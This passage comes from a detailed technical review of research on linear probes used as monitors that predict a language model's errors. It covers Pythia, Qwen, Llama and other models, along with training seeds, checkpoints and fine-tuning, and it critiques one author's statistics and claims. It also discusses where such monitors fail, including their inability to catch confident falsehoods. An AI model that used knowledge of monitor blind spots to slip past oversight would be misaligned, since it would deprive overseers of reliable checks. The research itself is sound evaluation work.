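| 1.4B, deduplicated data | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
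| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three low-scoring models are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, though they otherwise differ a lot. The 1.4B models have about 3.5 times as many parameters as the 410M model and are twice as wide, and one of them was trained on the deduplicated version of the Pile. Carmichael calls the low scores "observability collapse" and concludes that a model's architecture determines whether a probe can find the error signal.

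The signal in these models is weak but probably not zero. When Carmichael shuffled the labels ten times on Pythia 1.4B, the scores averaged −0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.036, and the probe with the real labels scored higher than all ten. The six higher scores also vary widely. Pythia 160M scores 0.174 above the 2.8B model, which scores only 0.102 above the 1.4B model.

The last column of the table is the correlation left after also controlling for what a small network can predict from the final layer. It is lowest in the same three models, which Carmichael reads as a second sign of the same collapse, but a low value is expected when the controlled score is already low. The share of the controlled score that remains is more informative. It is 41% on Pythia 410M, about the same as on the 2.8B and 12B models (42% and 41%), but only 3% on Pythia 1.4B. So the low scores may have different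 explanations, with a weak signal overall on the 410M model and a small remaining signal on the 1.4B model that the final layer almost entirely accounts for.

### Could the probe be at fault?

A bad choice of layer doesn't explain the low scores of the 410M and 1.4B models. Carmichael fitted a probe at every layer, then refitted it from seven new starting points at the most promising layers. The two models' scores stay near 0.10 at every layer, while those of the six higher-scoring models peak in the middle or later layers.

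The signal might also be present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Carmichael therefore trained probes with a hidden layer of 64 or 128 units, chose their settings on validation text, and compared them with linear probes on separate test text.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.293 | 0.339 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.174 | 0.198 |
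| Pythia 1.4B | 0.129 | 0.172 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 27 | 0.104 | 0.147 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.126 | 0.139 |

The nonlinear probes raised every model's score a little, but no low-scoring model reached the 0.21 that Carmichael requires for a healthy signal. That supports his view that linear probing isn't the main problem. However, Pythia 1.4B reached 0.172, which contradicts his statement that nonlinear probes lifted no collapsed model above his detection limit of 0.15. That score is almost the same as the linear score on Gemma 3 1B, which he counts as healthy because it scored 0.216 on the validation text. The comparison includes none of the six higher-scoring Pythia models, so it doesn't show how wide the gap within Pythia would be with nonlinear probes.

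Carmichael also emphasizes that the three low scores are within 0.006 of each other, but a single model's score varies by more than that when the procedure changes. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.106 in the main experiment, 0.127 when he collected the activations differently, and 0.139 when he defined the labels using separate documents. Pythia 1B scored 0.263 in that last test, so the gap between the two models remained, but the near-identical scores of the three low models are partly luck.

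Too little training data may still explain the 410M model's result, but it is less likely to explain the 1.4B model's, as discussed in the section on width.

### Is the architecture responsible?

Carmichael concedes that the Pythia results cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads. Both low-scoring sizes have 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other size has 24 layers or 16 heads. Either effect would also be odd, since models with fewer or more layers score well, as do models with fewer or more heads. Carmichael doesn't propose a reason why this combination would lower scores.

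The 1B and 1.4B models are the cleanest pair, but they differ in at least two ways besides their configuration, which he describes as the only difference. Biderman and colleagues trained the 1B model with a learning rate 1.5 times that of the 1.4B. According to a copy of the Pythia documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the developers also trained every model in the 16-bit number format fp16 except the 1B, which used bf16, a format that covers a wider range of values with less precision. They switched because the 1B model's loss had jumped late in training and they could not bring it back down.

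Neither learning rate nor numerical precision can explain the whole pattern. Pythia 410M had the same learning rate as the 1B model and scored low, while five models trained in fp16 scored well. Still, the pair is not a controlled experiment on architecture, because the two models differ in training and in several parts of their configuration. The 1B model has fewer layers and half as many heads, each twice as large.

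Carmichael's statistical test is weaker than it looks. He subtracted the average score of the two bad sizes from that of the six good ones, which gave a gap of 0.163, and compared it with the gap for every other way of choosing two sizes out of eight. The real grouping gives the largest gap of the 28 possible groupings, so p = 1/28, or 0.036.

However, the two lowest scores always give the largest gap, whatever the models have in common. The p-value would be right if Carmichael had picked out 24 layers and 16 heads before seeing any scores, but the grouping was based on the scores. A better question is how often the two lowest-scoring models would share an architecture by chance. Two of the 28 possible pairs have the same number of layers and heads (the 2.8B and 6.9B models also match), so the chance is 2/28, or 0.071. A researcher might have found a shared width or learning rate just as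 interesting. Six pairs share at least one of the four settings (layers, heads, width or learning rate), which raises the chance to 6/28, or 0.21.

Adding the deduplicated 1.4B model as a third low score lowers Carmichael's p-value to 0.012. This calculation treats the model as an independent case, although it shares its architecture and much of its training text with the ordinary 1.4B model. Its low score is useful evidence that the ordinary model's result is not a fluke of one training run. But Carmichael did not test deduplicated models at any of the higher-scoring sizes, although they exist. If they all scored well, the evidence that architecture explains the low scores would be stronger.

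GPT-2 Medium provides a more direct test because it has the same 24 layers, 16 heads and width of 1,024 as Pythia 410M. It scored 0.290, so this configuration does not always cause a low score. At most, it does so in combination with something else about Pythia, such as its training data or the details of its layers. For example, Biderman and colleagues ran each layer's attention and MLP parts in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs the MLP after the attention part. They also list OPT-350M as having the same architecture as Pythia 410M, and GPT-Neo 1.3B and OPT-1.3B as matching Pythia 1.4B. Probing these three released models would take little effort and show whether the configuration is a problem anywhere outside Pythia.

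Finding the cause would require training new models that differ only in depth or only in the number of heads, as Carmichael recommends.

### Other model families

Carmichael applied the same test to six other families:

| Family | Controlled score by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.215; 1.5B: 0.275; 3B: 0.263; 7B: 0.255; 14B: 0.214; 32B: 0.237 |
| GPT-2 | 124M: 0.288; 355M: 0.290; 774M: 0.291; 1.5B: 0.296 |
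| Llama 3 | 1B: 0.286; 3B: 0.091; 8B: 0.093 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.216; 4B: 0.191 |
| Mistral | 7B: 0.313 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8B: 0.300 |

Size makes little difference in Qwen2.5 and GPT-2. The Qwen2.5 scores rise and fall with no significant trend over a 64-fold range of sizes (p = 0.21), and the GPT-2 scores differ by less than 0.01. In Llama, however, the score falls by two-thirds between the 1B and 3B models.

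At 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 scores almost three times as high as Llama. Variation between probe seeds doesn't explain the gap, since the lowest of seven scores on the Qwen model was 0.225 and the highest on the Llama model was 0.102. Nor does the use of a linear control for confidence, since the Llama score fell to −0.005 when a small network replaced it. These checks make it fairly certain that the two released models differ, but they can't show why, because each company trained its model on its own data and with its own methods.

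Training seems to matter a great deal. Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, yet they scored 0.313, 0.240 and 0.093. Carmichael concludes that architecture decides the outcome within one training recipe, and that changing the recipe changes which architectures fail. This is a much weaker claim than the title of his paper, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. He also calls the comparisons between model families observational and bases his causal claim on Pythia alone.

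Knowing a model's family helps predict its score, though not reliably. Family membership accounted for 56.8% of the variance in scores, but this overstates its importance because a family with only one model, such as Mistral, can have no internal variation. Carmichael's permutation test for the effect of family gave p = 0.053. Leaving out GPT-2 raised p to 0.125, and leaving out Llama lowered it to 0.002, because the Llama models differ so much from one another.

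Outside Pythia, the division between high and low scores is also less clear. Gemma 3 4B lies between the two thresholds. Qwen2.5 14B averages 0.214, just above the upper one, but four of its seven probe seeds score near 0.185 and the other three near 0.251. An ordinary logistic regression has a single best solution, so the two clusters probably mean that training stopped before the probe reached it.

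The result also depends on the choice of controls. Adding entropy as a control lowers the score on Qwen2.5 7B to 0.103, which is about what the low-scoring models get without it. Carmichael's table of entropy-controlled scores includes neither of the 3B models, so it doesn't show whether Qwen and Llama would still differ at that size. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two standard controls removed 75.8% of the correlation, which implies a raw correlation of nearly 0.4, and a researcher who reported only the raw correlation would probably have called the probe a success.

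### How many more errors does a good probe catch?

A higher correlation helps a monitor only if it leads to more detected errors. Carmichael repeated the earlier GPT-2 error-catching test on five other models, again counting a token as an error if its loss was above the median.

| Model | Controlled score | Errors only the probe caught, 10% flagged | Errors only the probe caught, 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
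| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.255 | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.214 | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 8.4% | 11.6% |

The differences are small. The controlled score on Qwen2.5 7B is nearly three times that on Llama 3.1 8B, but at a 10% flag rate its probe caught only an extra 0.1% of the errors.

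The random baseline for GPT-2, 13.0% at a flag rate of 20%, implies that confidence had already caught about 35% of the errors. Random flags then hit a fifth of the remaining 65%:

$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.35) = 0.13$$

The same formula gives limits for the other models, for which Carmichael reports no random baseline. When half of all tokens are errors, flagging 20% of tokens can catch at most 40% of the errors, and flagging at random catches 20%. If confidence does at least as well as chance, random flags would catch errors that confidence misses amounting to between 12% and 16% of all errors. Every result in the last column is within or below this range. At a flag rate of 10%, the range is 8% to 9%, and every model except Llama 3.2 3B is above it. The probes therefore add something over random flags at low flag rates, but at most 3.4% of all errors, for Mistral 7B.

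The measure can also understate how well a probe detects errors. If a probe and confidence flag many of the same tokens, the measure doesn't count the errors among them toward the probe's score, even though the probe flagged them correctly. This is probably why Llama 3.2 3B scored below the random range.

A monitor could instead use confidence alone and flag more tokens. Carmichael's random baselines imply that on GPT-2, confidence catches about 19% of errors when it flags 10% of tokens and 35% when it flags 20%. Doubling the flag rate catches another 16% of errors, compared with 10.8% from adding the probe's flags at 10%. But adding the probe flags fewer extra tokens, because some of its flags overlap with those from confidence, so these figures don't show which method is more efficient. In the question-answering tests, Carmichael reports that confidence was more precise than the probe at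 every flag rate.

Those tests used three chat models and three sets of questions: 1,000 about a given passage (SQuAD 2.0), 1,000 from medical exams (MedQA), and 817 chosen to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Carmichael trained the probes only on Wikipedia text and averaged their scores over the tokens of each answer. These are the shares of wrong answers that only the probe flagged, at a flag rate of 20%:

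| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 10.9% | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| MedQA | 13.4% | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 12.7% | 10.9% | 13.1% |

Seven of the nine results fall between 10.9% and 13.4%. Carmichael's abstract describes this as one in eight of the errors that confidence misses, but the percentages are shares of all errors. Only two of the nine exceed the 13.0% that random flags would catch on GPT-2, though that baseline comes from a different task. The right baseline depends on how often each model is wrong and how well its confidence identifies errors. On MedQA, Qwen2.5 7B got 40% of the questions wrong, so by the same reasoning random flags would catch between 10% and 16% of the errors. The probe caught 13.4%, near the middle of that range.

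These results are not evidence that the probe is useful for answering questions. Carmichael acknowledges that he calculated no random baseline for these tasks and says the figures show only that the probe and confidence catch different errors, which two unrelated rankings always do to some extent. All three models also scored well on Wikipedia text. Without a low-scoring model such as Llama 3.1 8B, the tests can't show whether the controlled score predicts performance on questions.

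The probes mostly failed to detect false answers that a model gave to TruthfulQA questions with high confidence, with AUROCs of only 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556. By definition, confidence can't catch these errors, so a monitor needs a second signal most for them. Carmichael concludes that a probe for token-level errors does not detect fluent falsehoods that a model has learned.

### Properties that probes find in every model

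Probes for other properties give nearly the same result on every model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* used probes to predict a word's lemma and inflection from its activation. The lemma is the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and the inflection is the grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. The English results cover 20 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, including BERT, GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

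Several of them are models that Carmichael also tested. This table compares the results, with the inflection and lemma figures taken from halfway up each model:

| Model | Inflection accuracy | Inflection selectivity | Lemma accuracy | Carmichael's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.971 | 0.541 | 0.671 | 0.288 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.973 | 0.549 | 0.737 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.959 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.275 |
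| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.769 | 0.255 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.974 | 0.416 | 0.865 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.974 | 0.482 | 0.796 | 0.093 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest score for upcoming errors but ties for the highest accuracy on inflection, so its activations aren't hard to read in general.

Across all 20 models, inflection accuracy halfway up the stack of layers ranged from 0.944 to 0.978. Selectivity, which is this accuracy minus that of a probe trained on random labels for the same words, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, so memorising words can't explain most of the accuracy. Lemma accuracy was lower at the top of the stack than at the bottom in every model, but the drop ranged from 0.07 in OLMo 2 7B to 0.61 in DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Probing only one of these models would therefore have shown the direction of the change, but could have given a poor estimate of its size in the others.

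The agreement on inflection is less surprising given that accuracy was already between 0.90 and 0.94 at the bottom of the stack, where an activation contains little besides the word itself. An English word's form usually reveals its inflection, and a language model can hardly work without representing which word it is reading. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room for models to differ in accuracy, but the least accurate probe still had 2.5 times the error rate of the most accurate (5.6% versus 2.2%).

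The pattern also held in five other languages, though fewer models were tested on them. Turkish was the hardest. Its inflection accuracy was roughly 0.85 to 0.92, and its lemma accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. In the English data, common words and forms were easier to classify than rare ones, and this effect was stronger for lemmas. The experiments did not control for frequency, so the models may agree partly because the same words are common in all their training data.

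### Flat scores and falling errors on the same models

Wu and Wei's scaling laws seem to conflict with Carmichael's results most directly on Qwen2.5, the only model family both tested. Wu and Wei's truth probe had steadily less error as the models grew, while Carmichael's score was no better on the 32B model than on the 1.5B. Both results can be right because they measure different things.

A statement's truth label is the same for every model, so a larger model that knows more facts can give the probe a clearer signal about the same examples. Carmichael's labels instead come from each model's own losses. A larger model avoids many of a smaller one's errors, and those that remain may be harder to predict. Many may be impossible to predict, since a text can often continue in several reasonable ways. This limits how high any probe could score, and Carmichael doesn't estimate that limit for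 any model.

The controls also differ. Wu and Wei did not adjust their scores, while Carmichael removed the part that the model's confidence could explain. If larger models contain more information about their upcoming errors and their confidence also reflects more of it, the uncontrolled score could rise with size while the controlled one stays flat.

Wu and Wei tested no Llama or Pythia models, so their laws could be accurate for the families they studied and still fail to predict the sudden drops in these two. However, results from other probes suggest that Carmichael's low scores are specific to his target. Li and Kim had their highest success rate for grammaticality on Llama 3.1 8B. Roy and colleagues, who did not control for confidence, predicted errors on trivia questions slightly better on Pythia 1.4B than on Qwen2.5 7B. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe could identify the task assigned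 by a prompt in Pythia 1.4B but not in Pythia 160M, the model with Carmichael's highest score.

In the documentation for his code, Carmichael calls it plausible that other signals, such as factuality or deception, disappear in the same models, but says the paper doesn't establish this. He tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the documentation's claim that "architecture selection is a monitoring decision". A developer who wants to use this kind of probe should measure it on each candidate model, because neither the model's size nor its number of layers and heads reliably predicts the score.

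## Does the result depend on the training run and the checkpoint?

For nearly every Pythia size, Carmichael's score comes from the last checkpoint of a single training run. Another run of the same configuration would start from different random weights and process the training text in a different order, so it might give a different score. Refitting the probe many times on the same model can't measure that difference.

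### Probe seeds and pretraining seeds

A probe seed sets the random starting weights of the probe, and a pretraining seed sets those of the language model and usually the order of its training text. Trying a new probe seed takes minutes, but trying a new pretraining seed requires training another language model. Most papers therefore report only how much results vary between probe seeds.

Suppose a probe with seed p on training run m gets the score

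$$s_{mp} = \mu + a_m + e_{mp}$$

Here μ is the average score for the configuration, a_m is the amount by which run m differs from that average, and e_mp is the effect of the probe seed. The average over k probe seeds on one run then has a variance of

$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

Using more probe seeds shrinks only the second term. The first term can't be estimated from a single training run, because a_m is the same in every score.

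Carmichael's seven probes on Pythia 410M had a standard deviation of 0.0009, the smallest in his study, which gives their average a standard error of about 0.0003. If scores had a standard deviation of, say, 0.05 between pretraining runs, the real uncertainty about the configuration would be about 150 times larger. For GPT-2, where 20 probe seeds gave a 95% interval of 0.2817 to 0.2827, he acknowledges that the interval leaves out variation between datasets, checkpoints and model families.

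Logistic regression probes trained with different seeds should agree closely, because logistic regression has a single best solution. Differences between them mostly show whether the fit has converged.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) fitted probes for nine language tasks to BERT models from five pretraining seeds. The scores differed little between seeds, but the sets of directions that the probes used were more than 80 degrees apart, where 90 is the maximum. For models that shared their starting weights but trained on slightly different text, the angle was about 60 degrees. A probe's score can therefore be reproducible even when its directions are not. The large angles don't show that the models represent grammar differently, because two equivalent models can have activations that are rotated relative to each other.

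### Fifty Pythia runs

The largest public resource for this question is the set of extra Pythia runs that Trott used. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 new models, nine at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters), for a total of ten runs per size including the originals. Each new run has its own starting weights and order of training text.

Van der Wal and colleagues probed the models for seven properties: parts of speech, grammatical links, named entities, coreference (which words refer to the same thing), word meaning categories, sentiment and topic. The probes read a weighted mix of all layers, and the researchers scored them by accuracy across classes and by description length. Both measures improved mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and followed similar paths in every run. The paths for different model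 sizes had an average correlation of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.98 for description length. Much of that agreement may come from the steep early improvement that all the models share, so the correlations don't show that the final scores were equally close.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that representations are similar across seeds, although they show the spread only as bands in a plot. Most of the properties they probe for are basic linguistic ones, like the word inflections that probes detect in every model, so a less robust property might vary more.

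The models' outputs vary a good deal between runs. On two sets of science questions, different runs had similar accuracy, but their answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 at the end of training (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities across five runs per model size. The runs became more alike until about step 256, when all of them mostly predicted common words regardless of context. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they started.

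Differences between training runs could matter for Carmichael's probe, because its labels depend on each model's own losses. Models from two runs may have high loss on different tokens, and their probes would then be trained to predict different labels.

Two of the fifty runs, the 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss. They were the only runs more than two standard deviations from the average accuracy for their size. Statistics of their weights looked unusual long before their accuracy dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 training steps of these statistics to predict a run's final performance reliably. The original 410M run, which Carmichael probed, was not an outlier, so a failed training run probably doesn't explain its low score.

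The ten 410M runs could test his claim about architecture directly. If 24 layers and 16 heads cause a low score in Pythia, all ten should score near the original's 0.105, and the ten 160M runs should score near 0.382. If the 410M scores instead ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, the original result would be partly due to chance variation between runs. Nobody appears to have published this test, though it needs only new probes on existing models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) studied the predictions of all ten 410M runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used nine runs of the 14M model to study when and where attention heads form. Testing the 1.4B result in the same way would require new training runs, because PolyPythias stops at 410M.

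*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the release's "weight-seed" models vary neither the starting weights nor the data order, although their name suggests that only the starting weights differ. It is therefore worth checking the models before using them to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. Reusing a seed also doesn't guarantee the same model. The same study retrained the original 160M model twice with its original seed, using two software versions and fewer GPUs. One of the copies behaved quite differently from the other models in a test of whether a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

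### Pythia 1B and 1.4B during training

Carmichael followed two models through training, refitting the probe and recomputing its labels and controls at ten checkpoints. The table also gives the output-controlled residual.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | 1B score | 1.4B score | 1B residual | 1.4B residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.303 | 0.314 | 0.099 | 0.113 |
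| 2,000 | 4.2 | 0.288 | 0.231 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 8.4 | 0.226 | 0.254 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 8,000 | 16.8 | 0.242 | 0.156 | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| 16,000 | 33.6 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| 32,000 | 67.1 | 0.252 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.011 |
| 64,000 | 134.2 | 0.257 | 0.214 | 0.133 | 0.092 |
| 128,000 | 268.4 | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| 143,000 | 299.9 | 0.246 | 0.106 | 0.120 | 0.003 |

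Both models start near 0.30 and fall below the detection limit of 0.15 by step 16,000. The 1B model recovers by step 32,000. The 1.4B model rises to 0.214 at step 64,000, then falls again and ends at 0.106.

Probes found no signal in either model at step 16,000, but a clear signal in both at step 64,000. Variation between probe seeds can't explain these changes, since its standard deviation was at most 0.017 at any checkpoint, while the 1.4B score rose by 0.101 between steps 32,000 and 64,000. That rise is as large as the final gap between Pythia 1.4B and the lowest of the six higher-scoring sizes.

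The scores were still changing at the end of training. Over the last 15,000 steps, the 1B model's score rose by 0.040, while its perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) hardly changed, going from 20.4 to 20.6. A difference of 0.04 between two final checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their architectures, even when scores from different probe seeds agree to within 0.01.

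The difference between these two models is better supported. The 1B model scores higher at every checkpoint from step 8,000 onward, averaging 0.240 over the last four checkpoints against 0.140 for the 1.4B model. But the gap varies from 0.043 to 0.140, and Carmichael's figure for the final models is the largest. Calling the signal in the 1.4B model "erased" is also too strong, because the score had already recovered once from a similar level and might have done so again. He measured nothing between steps 64,000 and 128,000, although Pythia has a public checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. Probing the last 20 checkpoints would show how much of the final gap is a passing fluctuation.

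The cause of the shared dip is also unknown. Both models were trained on the same text in the same order, so a particular stretch of text could have affected both. The learning rate schedule could also have caused the dip. The PolyPythias runs could help test this because they use different text orders. If smaller models have such a dip and it occurs at the same step in every run, the order of the text is probably not the cause.

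The high early scores may come from information about the current word that the models don't yet use in their predictions. Carmichael argues instead that both models form a signal about the quality of their predictions, which training then preserves or removes. But Fehlauer and colleagues report that around step 256, Pythia models mostly output word frequencies whatever the context. The activation still identifies the current word, so a probe could learn that a common word usually follows "of" and a rarer one follows "New". That would predict the loss better than the model's confidence, which doesn't yet reflect this information. As the model learns to use context, its confidence should start to reflect it and the controlled score should fall, so the early decline might be ordinary learning. This explanation doesn't account for the later swings, and nobody has tested it.

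### Other properties during training

A different probe improves throughout training on the same 1.4B model, so no single checkpoint is best for every probe. This probe, from Ravulapalli and Chadha, identifies which task a prompt assigned to an entity. They measured its accuracy at several checkpoints of five Pythia models and summarised each trend with the rank correlation between accuracy and training step.

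| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Correlation with training step |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 |
| 410M | 10 | 0.47 |
| 1B | 14 | 0.89 |
| 1.4B | 7 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B | 7 | 0.96 |

The trends for the two smallest models are not statistically significant. At 1.4B, accuracy rose at each successive checkpoint. Only 2 of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven checkpoints are perfectly rising or falling, which gives p = 0.0004. That p-value comes from one training run, so it can't show that a run with another seed would behave the same way. They repeated the 1.4B measurement with new code at every public checkpoint and found the same rise, from 0.261 to 0.972. This makes a measurement error less likely, but it doesn't test other seeds either.

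The paper reports a similar rise for OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, at 1B (a correlation of 0.85 over 14 checkpoints) and 13B (0.68 over 17). It found no trend at 7B, where the six checkpoints cover only the first 34 billion tokens. These results are less reliable because the release omits the code that produced the probes, so nobody can check how the layers were chosen.

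### Fragility after accuracy levels off

Some probes reach nearly their final accuracy so early in training that their accuracy barely differs between later checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 240 sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" to probe OLMo-2 1B for morally loaded language. Accuracy averaged over the layers was 0.942 at step 4,000 and 0.953 at step 36,000.

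The study proposes measuring how much noise the probe can withstand. The procedure is to fit the probe on ordinary activations, add random noise to every entry of the test activations, and score the same probe again. The critical noise is the smallest tested noise level that brings accuracy below 0.6:

$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma \in S : \text{accuracy with noise } \sigma < 0.6\}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and S is the list of levels to try: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, plus 30 and 100 in some experiments. If no level is enough, σ* takes the highest value on the list. A representation with a low σ* is fragile.

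For a linear probe, σ* depends on how far the examples lie from the boundary between the two classes. The noise changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If every example lies on the correct side at distance m, the accuracy with noise is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This reaches 0.6 when σ is about 4m. Doubling the distance therefore doubles the noise that the probe can withstand, even if its accuracy without noise was already perfect.

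Testing only a few noise levels makes σ* a coarse measure. At a distance of 0.7, noise of 3 lowers accuracy to 0.592, so σ* is 3. At a distance of 0.8, the same noise lowers accuracy only to 0.605, so σ* rises to 10.

On OLMo-2 1B, the average critical noise (σ*) fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 while accuracy stayed flat, but most of that fall came from the scale of the activations rather than from the representation becoming more fragile. If all the activations in a layer shrink by half, their distances to the boundary and σ* shrink by half too, although the two classes are just as well separated. When Reblitz-Richardson measured the noise relative to the typical size of each layer's activations, the value stayed between 13.8 and 15.0. The same correction matters for comparing layers, because activations in late layers were about eight times as large as in early ones.

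One difference remained after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on a text by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases. The model trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, and its corrected critical noise was 0.44 lower than that of the model trained on fables and fairy tales (95% interval 0.01 to 0.91). The measure may therefore show differences that accuracy does not, but the evidence is thin, with only one fine-tuning run per text.

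### After fine-tuning

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chatbot, can also change a probe result, even if the researcher refits the probe. Carmichael compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.312 | +0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.291 | +0.035 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.339 | +0.026 |
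| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.237 | +0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.265 | +0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.275 | 0.266 | −0.009 |

Pythia 1B's score moved by 0.040 in the last tenth of its pretraining, and five of the changes are no larger than that. The exception is Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose score rose by almost half. Training the probe on more data raised the base score only to 0.248, so a lack of data may explain only part of the increase.

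In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) found larger changes on a grammar task. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. The researchers tested whether a probe could identify the right person in 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German.

| Model | Base accuracy | Instruction-tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.833 |
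| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.986 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.812 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.958 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.604 | 0.667 |

The drop on Llama 3.2 1B is from 39 correct sentences to 30. With n test items, an accuracy of p has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.056 for the base model and 0.070 for the tuned one. If the two results were independent, the drop of 0.188 would have a standard error of 0.090 and a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.36.

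Both models were given the same sentences, so their results are not independent. The comparison depends on how many sentences changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right. For example, p would be 0.004 if nine got worse and none improved, but 0.08 if 15 got worse and six improved. The 48 sentences also consist of 16 groups of three translations, so they provide less information than 48 unrelated sentences would. Lu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole groups, which gives 95% intervals between 0.23 and 0.42 wide for individual accuracies.

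The probe seeds give no hint of this uncertainty. On the tuned Llama 3.2 1B, all three seeds had an accuracy of exactly 0.625.

Lu and colleagues also report the best result over all layers and five ways of combining the words' activations, which means at least 80 probes for Llama 3.2 1B. If 80 unrelated probes had only chance accuracy on 48 sentences, the best would still get about two-thirds right on average. These probes are related, so the best would do somewhat worse, but an accuracy of 0.625 may still be no better than chance.

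When Lu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs missing from its training sentences, its accuracy on "promise"-type sentences dropped by at least 0.30 on all of the smaller models in their main comparison, including both versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the change after tuning may therefore reflect how easily the probe recognises particular verbs. The similar drop after tuning on Llama 3.2 3B makes a real effect of tuning in this family more likely, but both results come from the same 48 sentences. Carmichael tested no instruction-tuned Llama models, so the small changes he found don't contradict such an effect.

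Fine-tuning can also raise a probe's score. On OLMo-2 7B, the accuracy of Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe for assigned tasks rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. It then levelled off during two further stages of training. The model also got better at the task, with its errors falling from 194 in 400 trials to 58. With this many trials, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the rise in the probe's accuracy.

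All these comparisons fit a new probe to each version of the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested an old probe, fitted before reinforcement learning trained a 7B OLMo 3 model to write code. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during the training, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The smaller drop is uncertain, because elsewhere they report no trend for refitted probes on the same training run. Refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so a monitor's developers can't tell from an old probe's falling score alone how much of the information is still in the model.

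## Does the pretraining corpus decide what a probe can read?

The PolyPythias runs of each size learned from the same corpus in different orders. Changing the corpus could matter more than changing the order, because a model may not represent something that hardly appears in its training text. Training new models to test this is expensive, so the most detailed evidence comes from existing models with public corpora. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" appear together in the training text of three models. They then tested whether each model maps one to the other roughly linearly.

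### Linear relational embeddings

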